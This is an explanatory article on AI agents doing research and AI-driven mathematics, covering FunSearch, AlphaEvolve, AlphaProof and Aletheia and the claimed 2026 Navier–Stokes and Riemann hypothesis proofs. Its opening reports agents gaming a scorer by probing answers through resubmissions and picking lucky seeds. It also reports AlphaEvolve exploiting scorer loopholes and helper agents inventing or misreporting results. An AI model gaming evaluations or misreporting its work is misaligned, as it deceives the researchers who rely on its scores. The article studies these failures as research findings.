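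The agents were also very good at gaming the scorer. On mathematics problems they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, which let them ignore the weak teacher. On programming problems they ran the code to see whether it worked. One agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best by chance and used it to train the next generation. Agents also found that they could learn the correct answer for an example by changing that one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

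The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours. Tirelessness makes this problem worse because agents, unlike people, don't get bored of resubmitting nearly identical answers.

To check the 0.97 on material the agents had no chance to exploit, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods the agents had found on chat data to mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78, on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training systems. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

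Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's preferences badly, so the method may still work. But the agents had worked with models small enough to train in under two hours, and they tended to find tricks that suited those particular models and data. The agents scored very high on the problem they were given, but their work has not yet measurably improved a production model.

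### Whole projects without a scorer

Most research has no scorer that can separate good papers from bad ones, so peer review is the usual substitute. One of the AI Scientist's three papers passed peer review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. Its developers then withdrew the paper, as they had agreed beforehand. The version of the AI Scientist that wrote the three papers tries many lines of experiment as branches of a tree and continues the more promising ones.

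Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that such an acceptance is weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, another large conference, NeurIPS, had two committees review some of the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so a poor paper can be accepted by luck. If each of three poor papers had a one in four chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one getting in would be 58%. AI systems can also produce papers so cheaply that a developer could submit many and report only the successes, although Sakana did report all three of its papers.

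Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed reviewers. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave each to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version on the conference's six-point scale.

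The persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers thought the experiments were badly chosen, the conclusions went beyond the evidence, and the writing was very hard to follow.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents fixed all but one of these errors, a bug in the software that ran them, which the team patched by hand. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. So errors did not compound as p^n predicts, because the agents checked their work.

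The agents were bad at deciding what to do next. Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the reviewers' own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed and moved on to duller ones. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. With more than four days left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no good method existed, and it never went back to looking for one.

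The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. A reviewer built into the setup never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a good researcher might have concluded that the project needed a new approach.

Some of the failures do seem to result from how long the agents worked. Early on, the agents acknowledged rules about page limits and exploration time, but they later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the NeurIPS limit of nine pages. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to the software compressing the agents' earlier work, which removed the instructions or weakened their effect. A new copy of the agent that had just been given the page limit would probably have followed it.

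Poor judgement, rather than memory loss, caused most of the damage. The persona agent gave up its other ideas after five hours, which is early for a memory problem. Both agents could start helpers whose context windows contained none of the failed attempts, but they rarely used them to start over. The software bug also provided an accidental test of memory. It forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, each time with only its files and a short summary, yet the two papers failed in much the same way.

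The agents also managed their budgets badly, but none of them ran out of stamina. Both Opus agents stopped too soon, with more than half of their model credits unspent, even though they could check the balance at any time and knew that their own reviewer still rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues then reran the table-data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own Codex software. That agent spent its $3,000 too fast, in just over two days, and had almost nothing left for the writing. The second run also repeated most of the other failures, so the original software is less likely to have caused them.

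Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own views on how to answer the questions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, a bias they disclose. The agents had to submit something, so they could not report that six days had produced nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

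METR's November update suggests that newer models have not closed the gap. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task close to its own researchers' daily work. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies can easily train models on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because nobody will know for months whether the choice was good.

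## How machines search for new mathematics

Agents do badly on open-ended projects partly because they get no feedback on whether a direction is any good. Mathematics provides more feedback, since a computer can often check a result that nobody knows how to find. Machines now search for new mathematics in three main ways. They revise programs to raise a score, build proofs in Lean one step at a time, or write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and criticize them. In each case a model proposes something, a check accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again.

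### Program search with a scorer

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, evolves short programs that produce mathematical objects. One of its targets was the cap set problem, in which the points are all strings of n digits, with each digit 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, as in 00, 11 and 22. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. For n = 2, the largest cap set has four points, for instance 00, 01, 10 and 11. For n = 8, there are 6,561 points and far too many possible sets to try them all.

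Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, gave FunSearch two pieces of code. One was a scorer that checks a set and counts its points. The other was a skeleton that builds a set by repeatedly adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch had to find only the function that assigns the priorities, which it did in a loop:

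1. FunSearch picks two priority functions from its collection, favouring high scorers, and shows them to a language model in order of score.
2. The model writes a new version, which may combine ideas from both.
3. The skeleton uses the new function to build a set, and the scorer counts the points.
4. If the function crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid set, FunSearch throws it away. Otherwise the function joins the collection.

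The first function gave every point the same priority. If ties go to the smallest number, the skeleton picks exactly the points that contain no 2, or 256 points for n = 8. FunSearch eventually found a function that builds a set of 512, larger than any known before.

FunSearch's results took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs found the set of size 512. Ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding it. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, FunSearch keeps several separate collections of programs. Every four hours it empties the weaker half of the collections and restarts each with a top program from one of the others.

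FunSearch returns a short program rather than a list of points, so people can read it and learn from it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used it to study how fast the largest cap set grows. The set's size is roughly Cⁿ in n dimensions, and mathematicians had shown that C is at least 2.2180. FunSearch raised this lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that its program treated certain groups of three digits symmetrically, so they limited the search to symmetric solutions and got 2.2202. Most of the improvement therefore came after people had read the program. The best proven upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

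AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works like FunSearch but uses stronger models. It can rewrite whole files of code and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They mostly had it evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than programs that write one down directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model can set off millions of quick trials.

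AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of a set of 67 problems, beat it on several and fell short on others. On an earlier set of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Its best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. A month after AlphaEvolve's discovery, Dumas and Pernet used a symmetry in its solution to find a version that needs no complex numbers (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025).

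Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own computing, where the scorer measures speed or waste. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken up only about 5% of that time. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had taken two days to find better rules for managing caches (small stores of frequently used data), where earlier work had taken people months. These are Google's own figures. The cache result suggests that search can reach a particular result much sooner, but a large improvement in one part of a process may speed up the whole only slightly, as it did in Gemini's training.

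Program search works poorly when the scorer is flawed or gives too little guidance. AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes, for example when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scorer tested it only at sample points. It does best when the score rewards small improvements. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, scoring the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the touching pairs, because a distance score gives near misses some credit.

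The method can prove that an arrangement exists, but not that one is impossible. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to make 593 spheres touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, but failing to find an arrangement of 594 would not prove that none exists.

AlphaEvolve always did much better when a subject expert used it. In one experiment it had to find small sets of a certain kind in a finite plane of q² points. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, which is far more for large q, it soon found sets that were nearly that good and eventually found ones that were as good. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that are already within reach of current mathematics but that people had missed because the right combination of standard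 ideas takes so long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Proof search in Lean

Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought theorem proving fell outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to give an unfinished proof a useful score. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, addresses this by learning to estimate how much of a proof is left.

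AlphaProof starts with a statement written in Lean. At every point in a proof, Lean displays what may be assumed and what remains to be shown. AlphaProof's neural network takes this as input and proposes several next steps, such as introducing a new quantity or splitting the goal into two. Lean rejects the invalid steps and displays the new situation after each valid one. The network also estimates how many more steps each branch needs, and the search concentrates on the promising branches. If the search succeeds, the output is a complete proof that Lean has checked.

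*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network learned to do this. It first imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. A language model then translated about a million mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and the network trained on its successes. Translation errors did little harm in training, since a mistranslated statement is still a valid exercise, but they matter a lot when someone wants a proof of a particular theorem. This stage took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

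Unlike most agents, AlphaProof can also learn while it works on a single problem. For a hard problem, it generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before trying the original again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than the contestants had, so its success depended on sustained computation rather than speed.

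Hubert and colleagues also measured how much persistence helps by testing AlphaProof on past IMO problems, again excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
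| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first and solves roughly twice as many problems. More computing kept solving more problems, but at a steeply falling rate. It may still be worthwhile if the problems that need 500 chip-days are the ones people care about.

AlphaProof's results were also uneven. With training on variants, it solved about 76% of the IMO problems in number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It works best when Lean's library already contains the concepts it needs. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this limit while studying Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found new examples, and Gemini Deep Think, a Google model built for long reasoning, proved a formula for the size of the three-dimensional sets. AlphaProof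 translated that proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

Later provers rely more on ordinary language. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 alternate explanations in words with Lean code. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by Paul Erdős in January 2026, and how Harmonic's system Aristotle translated them into Lean. One model can thus look for the idea behind a proof in ordinary language, in which most mathematics is written, while another translates the proof into Lean.

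### Proofs in ordinary language

Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini Deep Think, takes problems in words and writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a generator drafts a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes and a reviser tries to repair them, and the process then repeats. Aletheia can also search the literature, so it can draw on results that nobody has put into Lean.

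In a study of 700 Erdős problems, Aletheia solved four open ones without human help. It also took part in First Proof, a test made up of ten lemmas from the unpublished research of eleven mathematicians. The proofs weren't public, so a model could not have memorized them. A majority of the assessors accepted Aletheia's answers to six of the ten, and reviewers judged that an internal OpenAI model had solved about five correctly. These results are impressive for real research problems, although a mathematician had already chosen each lemma and knew that it had a proof of manageable length.

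The weak point of this method is the verifier, because a language model can accept a bad step that Lean would reject. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that such agents are prone to invented claims and subtle gaps, particularly when they judge their own long proofs. A common remedy is to hide the prover's reasoning from the verifier. The system in *QED* (2026) separates the two because they tended to reason in circles when they shared a context. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. With so few cases, though, the true share of bad proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as about 16%.

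Rethlas, one of several open-source agents that Liu helped develop, separates the roles in a similar way. The author keeps its memory between rounds, including a record of failed approaches, while each draft goes to a fresh referee that receives only the draft and its references. Rethlas also blocks literature searches in every other round, so that the author can't always rely on published work. On one algebra question, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found the right argument in 44 minutes.

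Even that proof had a small mistake. It needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and Rethlas's rules require the agent to quote every outside result in full. To avoid quoting the book, the agent cited a survey, but the survey's version of the theorem left out the part the proof needed.

A single author and referee also have trouble with long proofs, because the author has to reread the whole draft every round. Danus, a later system from the same project, therefore divides the work among several agents. A leader assigns small problems to workers, and a fresh verifier checks each proof. Results that pass join a shared graph that records which facts depend on which. Other workers can then use them without rereading the proofs. If someone later finds a mistake in a fact, Danus removes it along with everything built on it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents also exchanged partial results, on a much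 larger scale.

Liu describes a test of Danus on a problem about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of independent vectors. A colleague had just solved the problem but delayed publishing the solution. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress, and none of three Rethlas runs produced a proof that passed Rethlas's own referee. Seven Danus workers solved it in about five days, with roughly 50 hours of active work. They established 3,157 facts, 499 of which were needed to prove the main theorem.

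A proof with that many parts needs a very reliable verifier. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that Danus accepts facts after review by a language model, which is not a formal check. Small errors compound here as they do over a long run. If errors are independent, the error rate per fact must be below about 0.14% for an even chance that all 499 facts are right. Some errors would be easy to repair, but with so little room for error, a group of agents needs a stricter verifier than a single author does.

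Pharos is a newer version of Danus for stronger models. Its workers spend one to two hours on each fact, compared with about ten minutes in Danus. Using GPT-6 Astra, Pharos found a new algebraic proof of a known result, the Hartshorne conjecture, in just under 20 hours without human help. The proof used only four of the 273 facts Pharos produced. When experts gave it hints at the start, it found the same proof in under 12 hours.

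These comparisons come from a co-developer and don't control for the amount of computation. Liu compares a group of agents working for hours or days with a single model in its web interface. The groups may have won because of how they shared facts, because they did far more work, or both. A fairer test would give a single agent and a group the same number of tokens.

### Why mathematics suits tireless search

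Testing a mathematical idea needs no laboratory and can be very cheap, because a failed attempt uses only some computing. For one of the simpler AlphaEvolve problems, Georgiev and colleagues found that the most economical way to beat the published bound was to run a cheap model many times, for a total of a few dollars. AlphaProof can also save its position in a proof, try a step and go back if it fails, which a chemist can't do after mixing two liquids.

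Automatic checking also makes a very low success rate acceptable. If an expert needed a day to read each proof, reading all 214 of QED's candidates would take most of a working year, but reading only the 17 its verifier accepted would take less than a month. Without the verifier, more attempts would mostly mean more reading for the expert. The advantage depends on a check that is reliable and uses few resources, and only Lean and simple scorers clearly meet both conditions.

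A correct lemma stays correct, so an agent can build on what another agent proved days earlier. Copies of an agent can also divide up the search, though imperfectly. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve beat a published bound much sooner with 20 parallel threads than with two, but the run with 20 threads used more language model calls in total.

A research problem may have no solution that uses existing methods, and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms. A tireless agent could work on one of these forever without finding out that its search was futile. Liu adds that areas of mathematics differ a lot, so success in combinatorics may not carry over to low-dimensional topology, where some arguments depend on pictures and are hard to write down rigorously.

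### What a scorer cannot supply

FunSearch's scorer can rank a cap set of 512 points above one of 256, but people had to decide that cap sets were worth studying, define them and choose to reward larger ones. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a well-known problem. Setup can take much longer when people are unsure what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

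Proof systems have the same limitation, because Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is important. Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof's competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones. They regard giving AI mathematical taste as an open problem. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) had an agent run experiments for more than 20 hours without help, but left people to set the question and redirect the work when necessary.

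Rethlas can solve a problem without following up on the result. Mathematicians had conjectured that certain polynomials attached to matroids have only real zeros, and that their coefficients follow a regular pattern called log-concavity. Liu and a co-author asked Rethlas only about the first conjecture, and it found a counterexample in just under five hours. Liu and the co-author then turned the counterexample into a general method, explained it geometrically and used it to refute both conjectures at once. Rethlas did none of this further work because it had not been asked to, but a good mathematician probably would have looked beyond the original question.

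Machines have helped people form conjectures for some time. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, published in 2021, observed that earlier conjecture-making systems were either useful but hard to extend to other areas, or general but yet to produce anything mathematically valuable. The systems of 2026 are much more flexible. When AlphaProof invents variants of a problem, or a Pharos leader divides one into 30 possible lines of attack, it is in a sense choosing questions. An agent can judge a lemma by whether it helps prove a theorem that somebody else chose, but it has no such test for a new research programme, so choosing a research problem may not be the same skill on a larger scale.

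The best example so far of a machine supplying a definition comes from work by two mathematicians, Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch. They had similar results about two problems, one on networks of curves and the other on colliding particles. Bosch suggested to Pharos that a common framework might exist. Within an hour, it wrote a manuscript that brought both problems under one definition, using ideas from Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of describing motion. Claude Fable 5.1 alone had failed to find a common framework. When Pharos was then asked to tighten the bounds, it lowered an upper bound from 8 to 3.98 and improved the corresponding lower bound.

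The definition was Pharos's own and had some mathematical use beyond renaming old results. But Bosch had already guessed that a framework existed, which may have been the harder part. He and Shelley also spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude's help before posting it. A computer can check the new bounds, but the definition's value depends on whether other mathematicians find uses for it, which may take years to learn.

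## The mathematical results of 2026 and how quickly they came

At first, these search methods mostly solved problems that few people outside a specialty had heard of. Between May and November 2026, AI systems also settled several famous ones.

| Problem | Open since | Result announced in 2026 | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 20 May | OpenAI |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July | Anthropic |
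| Navier–Stokes problem | 1934 | 8 September | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November | Anthropic |

### The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. For large n, a square grid gives many pairs. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point well inside the grid has four others at the right distance. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, it has twelve: four that are five steps away along the grid lines, and eight that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Some finer grids do better still, though the gain is slow, and in 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement does much better than these grids.

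In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the conjecture. Understanding AI calls this the first time a language model had settled even a somewhat famous problem.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has such an inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes, is the same nonzero number everywhere.

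One Sunday night in July, Levent Alpöge announced on X that Anthropic's top model had that day found a counterexample to a problem that had stood for 87 years, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Mathematicians can check a counterexample of this kind by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that the map sends to the same output. A day is very short for a problem this old, but it doesn't include any earlier failed attempts.

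### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that they have solutions in a generalized sense. He left open whether a motion that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity.

For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

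f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The terms on the right describe how the velocity changes at a fixed point, how the fluid carries its own motion along, how pressure differences push it and how friction smooths it out.

One can easily write down a fluid motion whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force f that would produce it. Usually f becomes infinite too, and the fluid breaks down only because of that. The hard part is finding a motion for which the equation's terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

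The agents in the OpenAI run described earlier found such a motion. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Its core shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

The outside force affects what the proof settles. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and it accepts any of four answers to this one. Proving version A or B means showing that the motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force, in unlimited space for A or in a box that repeats in every direction for B. Proving version C or D means showing that some smooth outside force can make the motion break down in the same two settings.

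OpenAI's agents proved C and D. Their September proof answers the prize problem as the institute wrote it, but A could still be true, because a fluid might break down only when something pushes it. Understanding AI reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and launched the first agents on 1 September. The agents had a proof on 5 September, after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it, so finding and checking the proof took less than four and a half days.

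OpenAI's researchers made several important decisions during those days. They chose the problems and added some easier ones, including whether a fluid without viscosity can break down. When nearly 100 agents settled that question, the researchers judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target and gave the agents working on it the new solution to build on. They later switched those agents to a further-trained version of the model.

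Metz reports in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* that the researchers also passed ideas between groups of agents, a job they compared to a bumble bee's. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment handled decisions of this kind badly, including when to change direction and which early result to pursue. We don't know whether OpenAI's agents would have found the proof if people had left them alone with the original problem.

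### The rumour and the dispute over credit

OpenAI began the work because of a rumour. On 31 August Alpöge posted "Augustus Mirabilis" on X. Hindustan Times reports that people at OpenAI thought this meant Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. The next day OpenAI heard that two of the problems had been solved, and it set its new model to work on all those still open.

The rumour was wrong. Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved a blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* calls these equations a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned what the pair had solved only after completing its own proof. Even a false rumour can help a research group, because a problem that a rival seems to have just solved looks like a much better use of 10,000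 agents than one that nobody has solved.

Alpöge and Buckmaster had started from the ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blowups with outside forces too rough to count for the prize. Alpöge and Buckmaster used language models to extend this programme to smooth forces. Progress was slow for most of a year, but in mid-August they obtained the Euler result.

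Buckmaster made the Euler result public the night before OpenAI's announcement. Scientific American reports that he alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins. He said the company's model had solved its own Euler problem, the one without an outside force, independently and by totally different means. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

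OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But the pair had used OpenAI's Codex, and the company says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios raises the wider question of whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work.

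Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI says it offered to release the two results together. It recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force and does not intend to claim the Millennium prize.

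The dispute affects how to read the 88-hour figure. If the agents chose the route through a smooth force without any information from Alpöge and Buckmaster, they went from a problem statement to a proof in that time, with some human direction. If the pair's drafts had improved the model, part of the pair's year of work should be counted too. The public accounts don't settle which is true. Either way, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

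### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results at once. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, covers 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. The results came from the unreleased model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Two of the most important results concern L-functions, which are relatives of the Riemann zeta function. The inputs to these functions are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The zeta function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. L-functions describe finer patterns, such as how many primes end in 3 and how many in 7.

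The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the zeros of the zeta function all have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends this claim to L-functions. The closer a zero's real part is to 1, the more it disturbs the pattern of the primes. The generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros stay at least some fixed distance below 1.

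Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the October release included a proof of this weaker statement and a separate proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would be real zeros of certain L-functions extremely close to 1, so the first result implies the second.

The number theorist Andrew Granville found the Landau–Siegel result in some ways the more emotional of the two. He and others had tried and failed for decades to prove it. Within a few weeks of the release, other mathematicians had posted much simpler versions of the proof, several with the help of AI. One of these, by the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, is three pages long.

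The Landau–Siegel result is good evidence that AI can reach a result sooner than people would have, because experts had worked on the problem for a long time without success. The total of 722 results is weaker evidence about speed, because it counts minor and major results equally. But if "faster" just means more results per year, the release represents a very large increase.

### The Riemann hypothesis

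A formula that estimates the number of primes below a trillion gives about 37.6 billion, which is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the estimate stays good for numbers too large to check. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for any x of at least 2,657 is less than

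√x · ln x / 8π

At a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, so the actual error is well within it. The limit grows with x but shrinks as a fraction of the number of primes.

In August, Anthropic reported a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The company had asked an unreleased research version of Claude for a proof, and Claude instead increased the share of zeros known to have a real part of 1/2. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined the work. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof than it had been a week earlier.

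On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, along with the generalized version. He published the proof only as Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. He had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where polynomials replace whole numbers. His method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even if repeated zeros count more than once. To limit the number of solutions to an equation, we can build a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each of these zeros repeats ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. More repetitions at the same degree would give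 a lower limit.

Mathematicians use derivatives to build such a polynomial, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Stepanov's method did not carry over to them. Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another in a different setting. Each lift plays roughly the role of a repetition.

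Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested √X lifts, or a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". In remarks that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says there were tens of such moments.

By the same account, Alpöge's contribution came earlier. He had the idea of combining two very different arguments, one of them new, that worked together in a simplified setting. He then steered the work to a similar setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

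The work took about six weeks. Its timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result called the "Stepanov determinant". By 20 October Alpöge and Claude were trying various approaches to the distribution of primes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. They made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods, and reached the generalized hypothesis the next day. Alpöge worked through whole nights as they neared the proof.

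These details are less certain than the proof. Alpöge says that Claude compiled the timeline. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he says he has not yet mastered some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He based his description of Claude's part of the argument on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He works for Anthropic and published the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. All this makes it hard to judge how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude, though it doesn't cast doubt on the Lean proof.

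Alpöge has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used, so we can't estimate the effort as we can for Navier–Stokes. We also can't tell why Claude succeeded in November after failing in August. Alpöge may have had a better model, and his steering or OpenAI's October result could also have made the difference.

Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that the institute has not decided who would receive the prize money, according to NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026). The institute has time to decide because a solution must first appear in a peer-reviewed publication and survive at least two years of scrutiny, Business Today reports.

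### What forecasters expected

Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, including Alpöge, who had thought he had decades. Forecasts on Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s in July and in 2035 just before the announcement. In October the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that a proof would not come before 2050 and would need people and a new kind of AI working together, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

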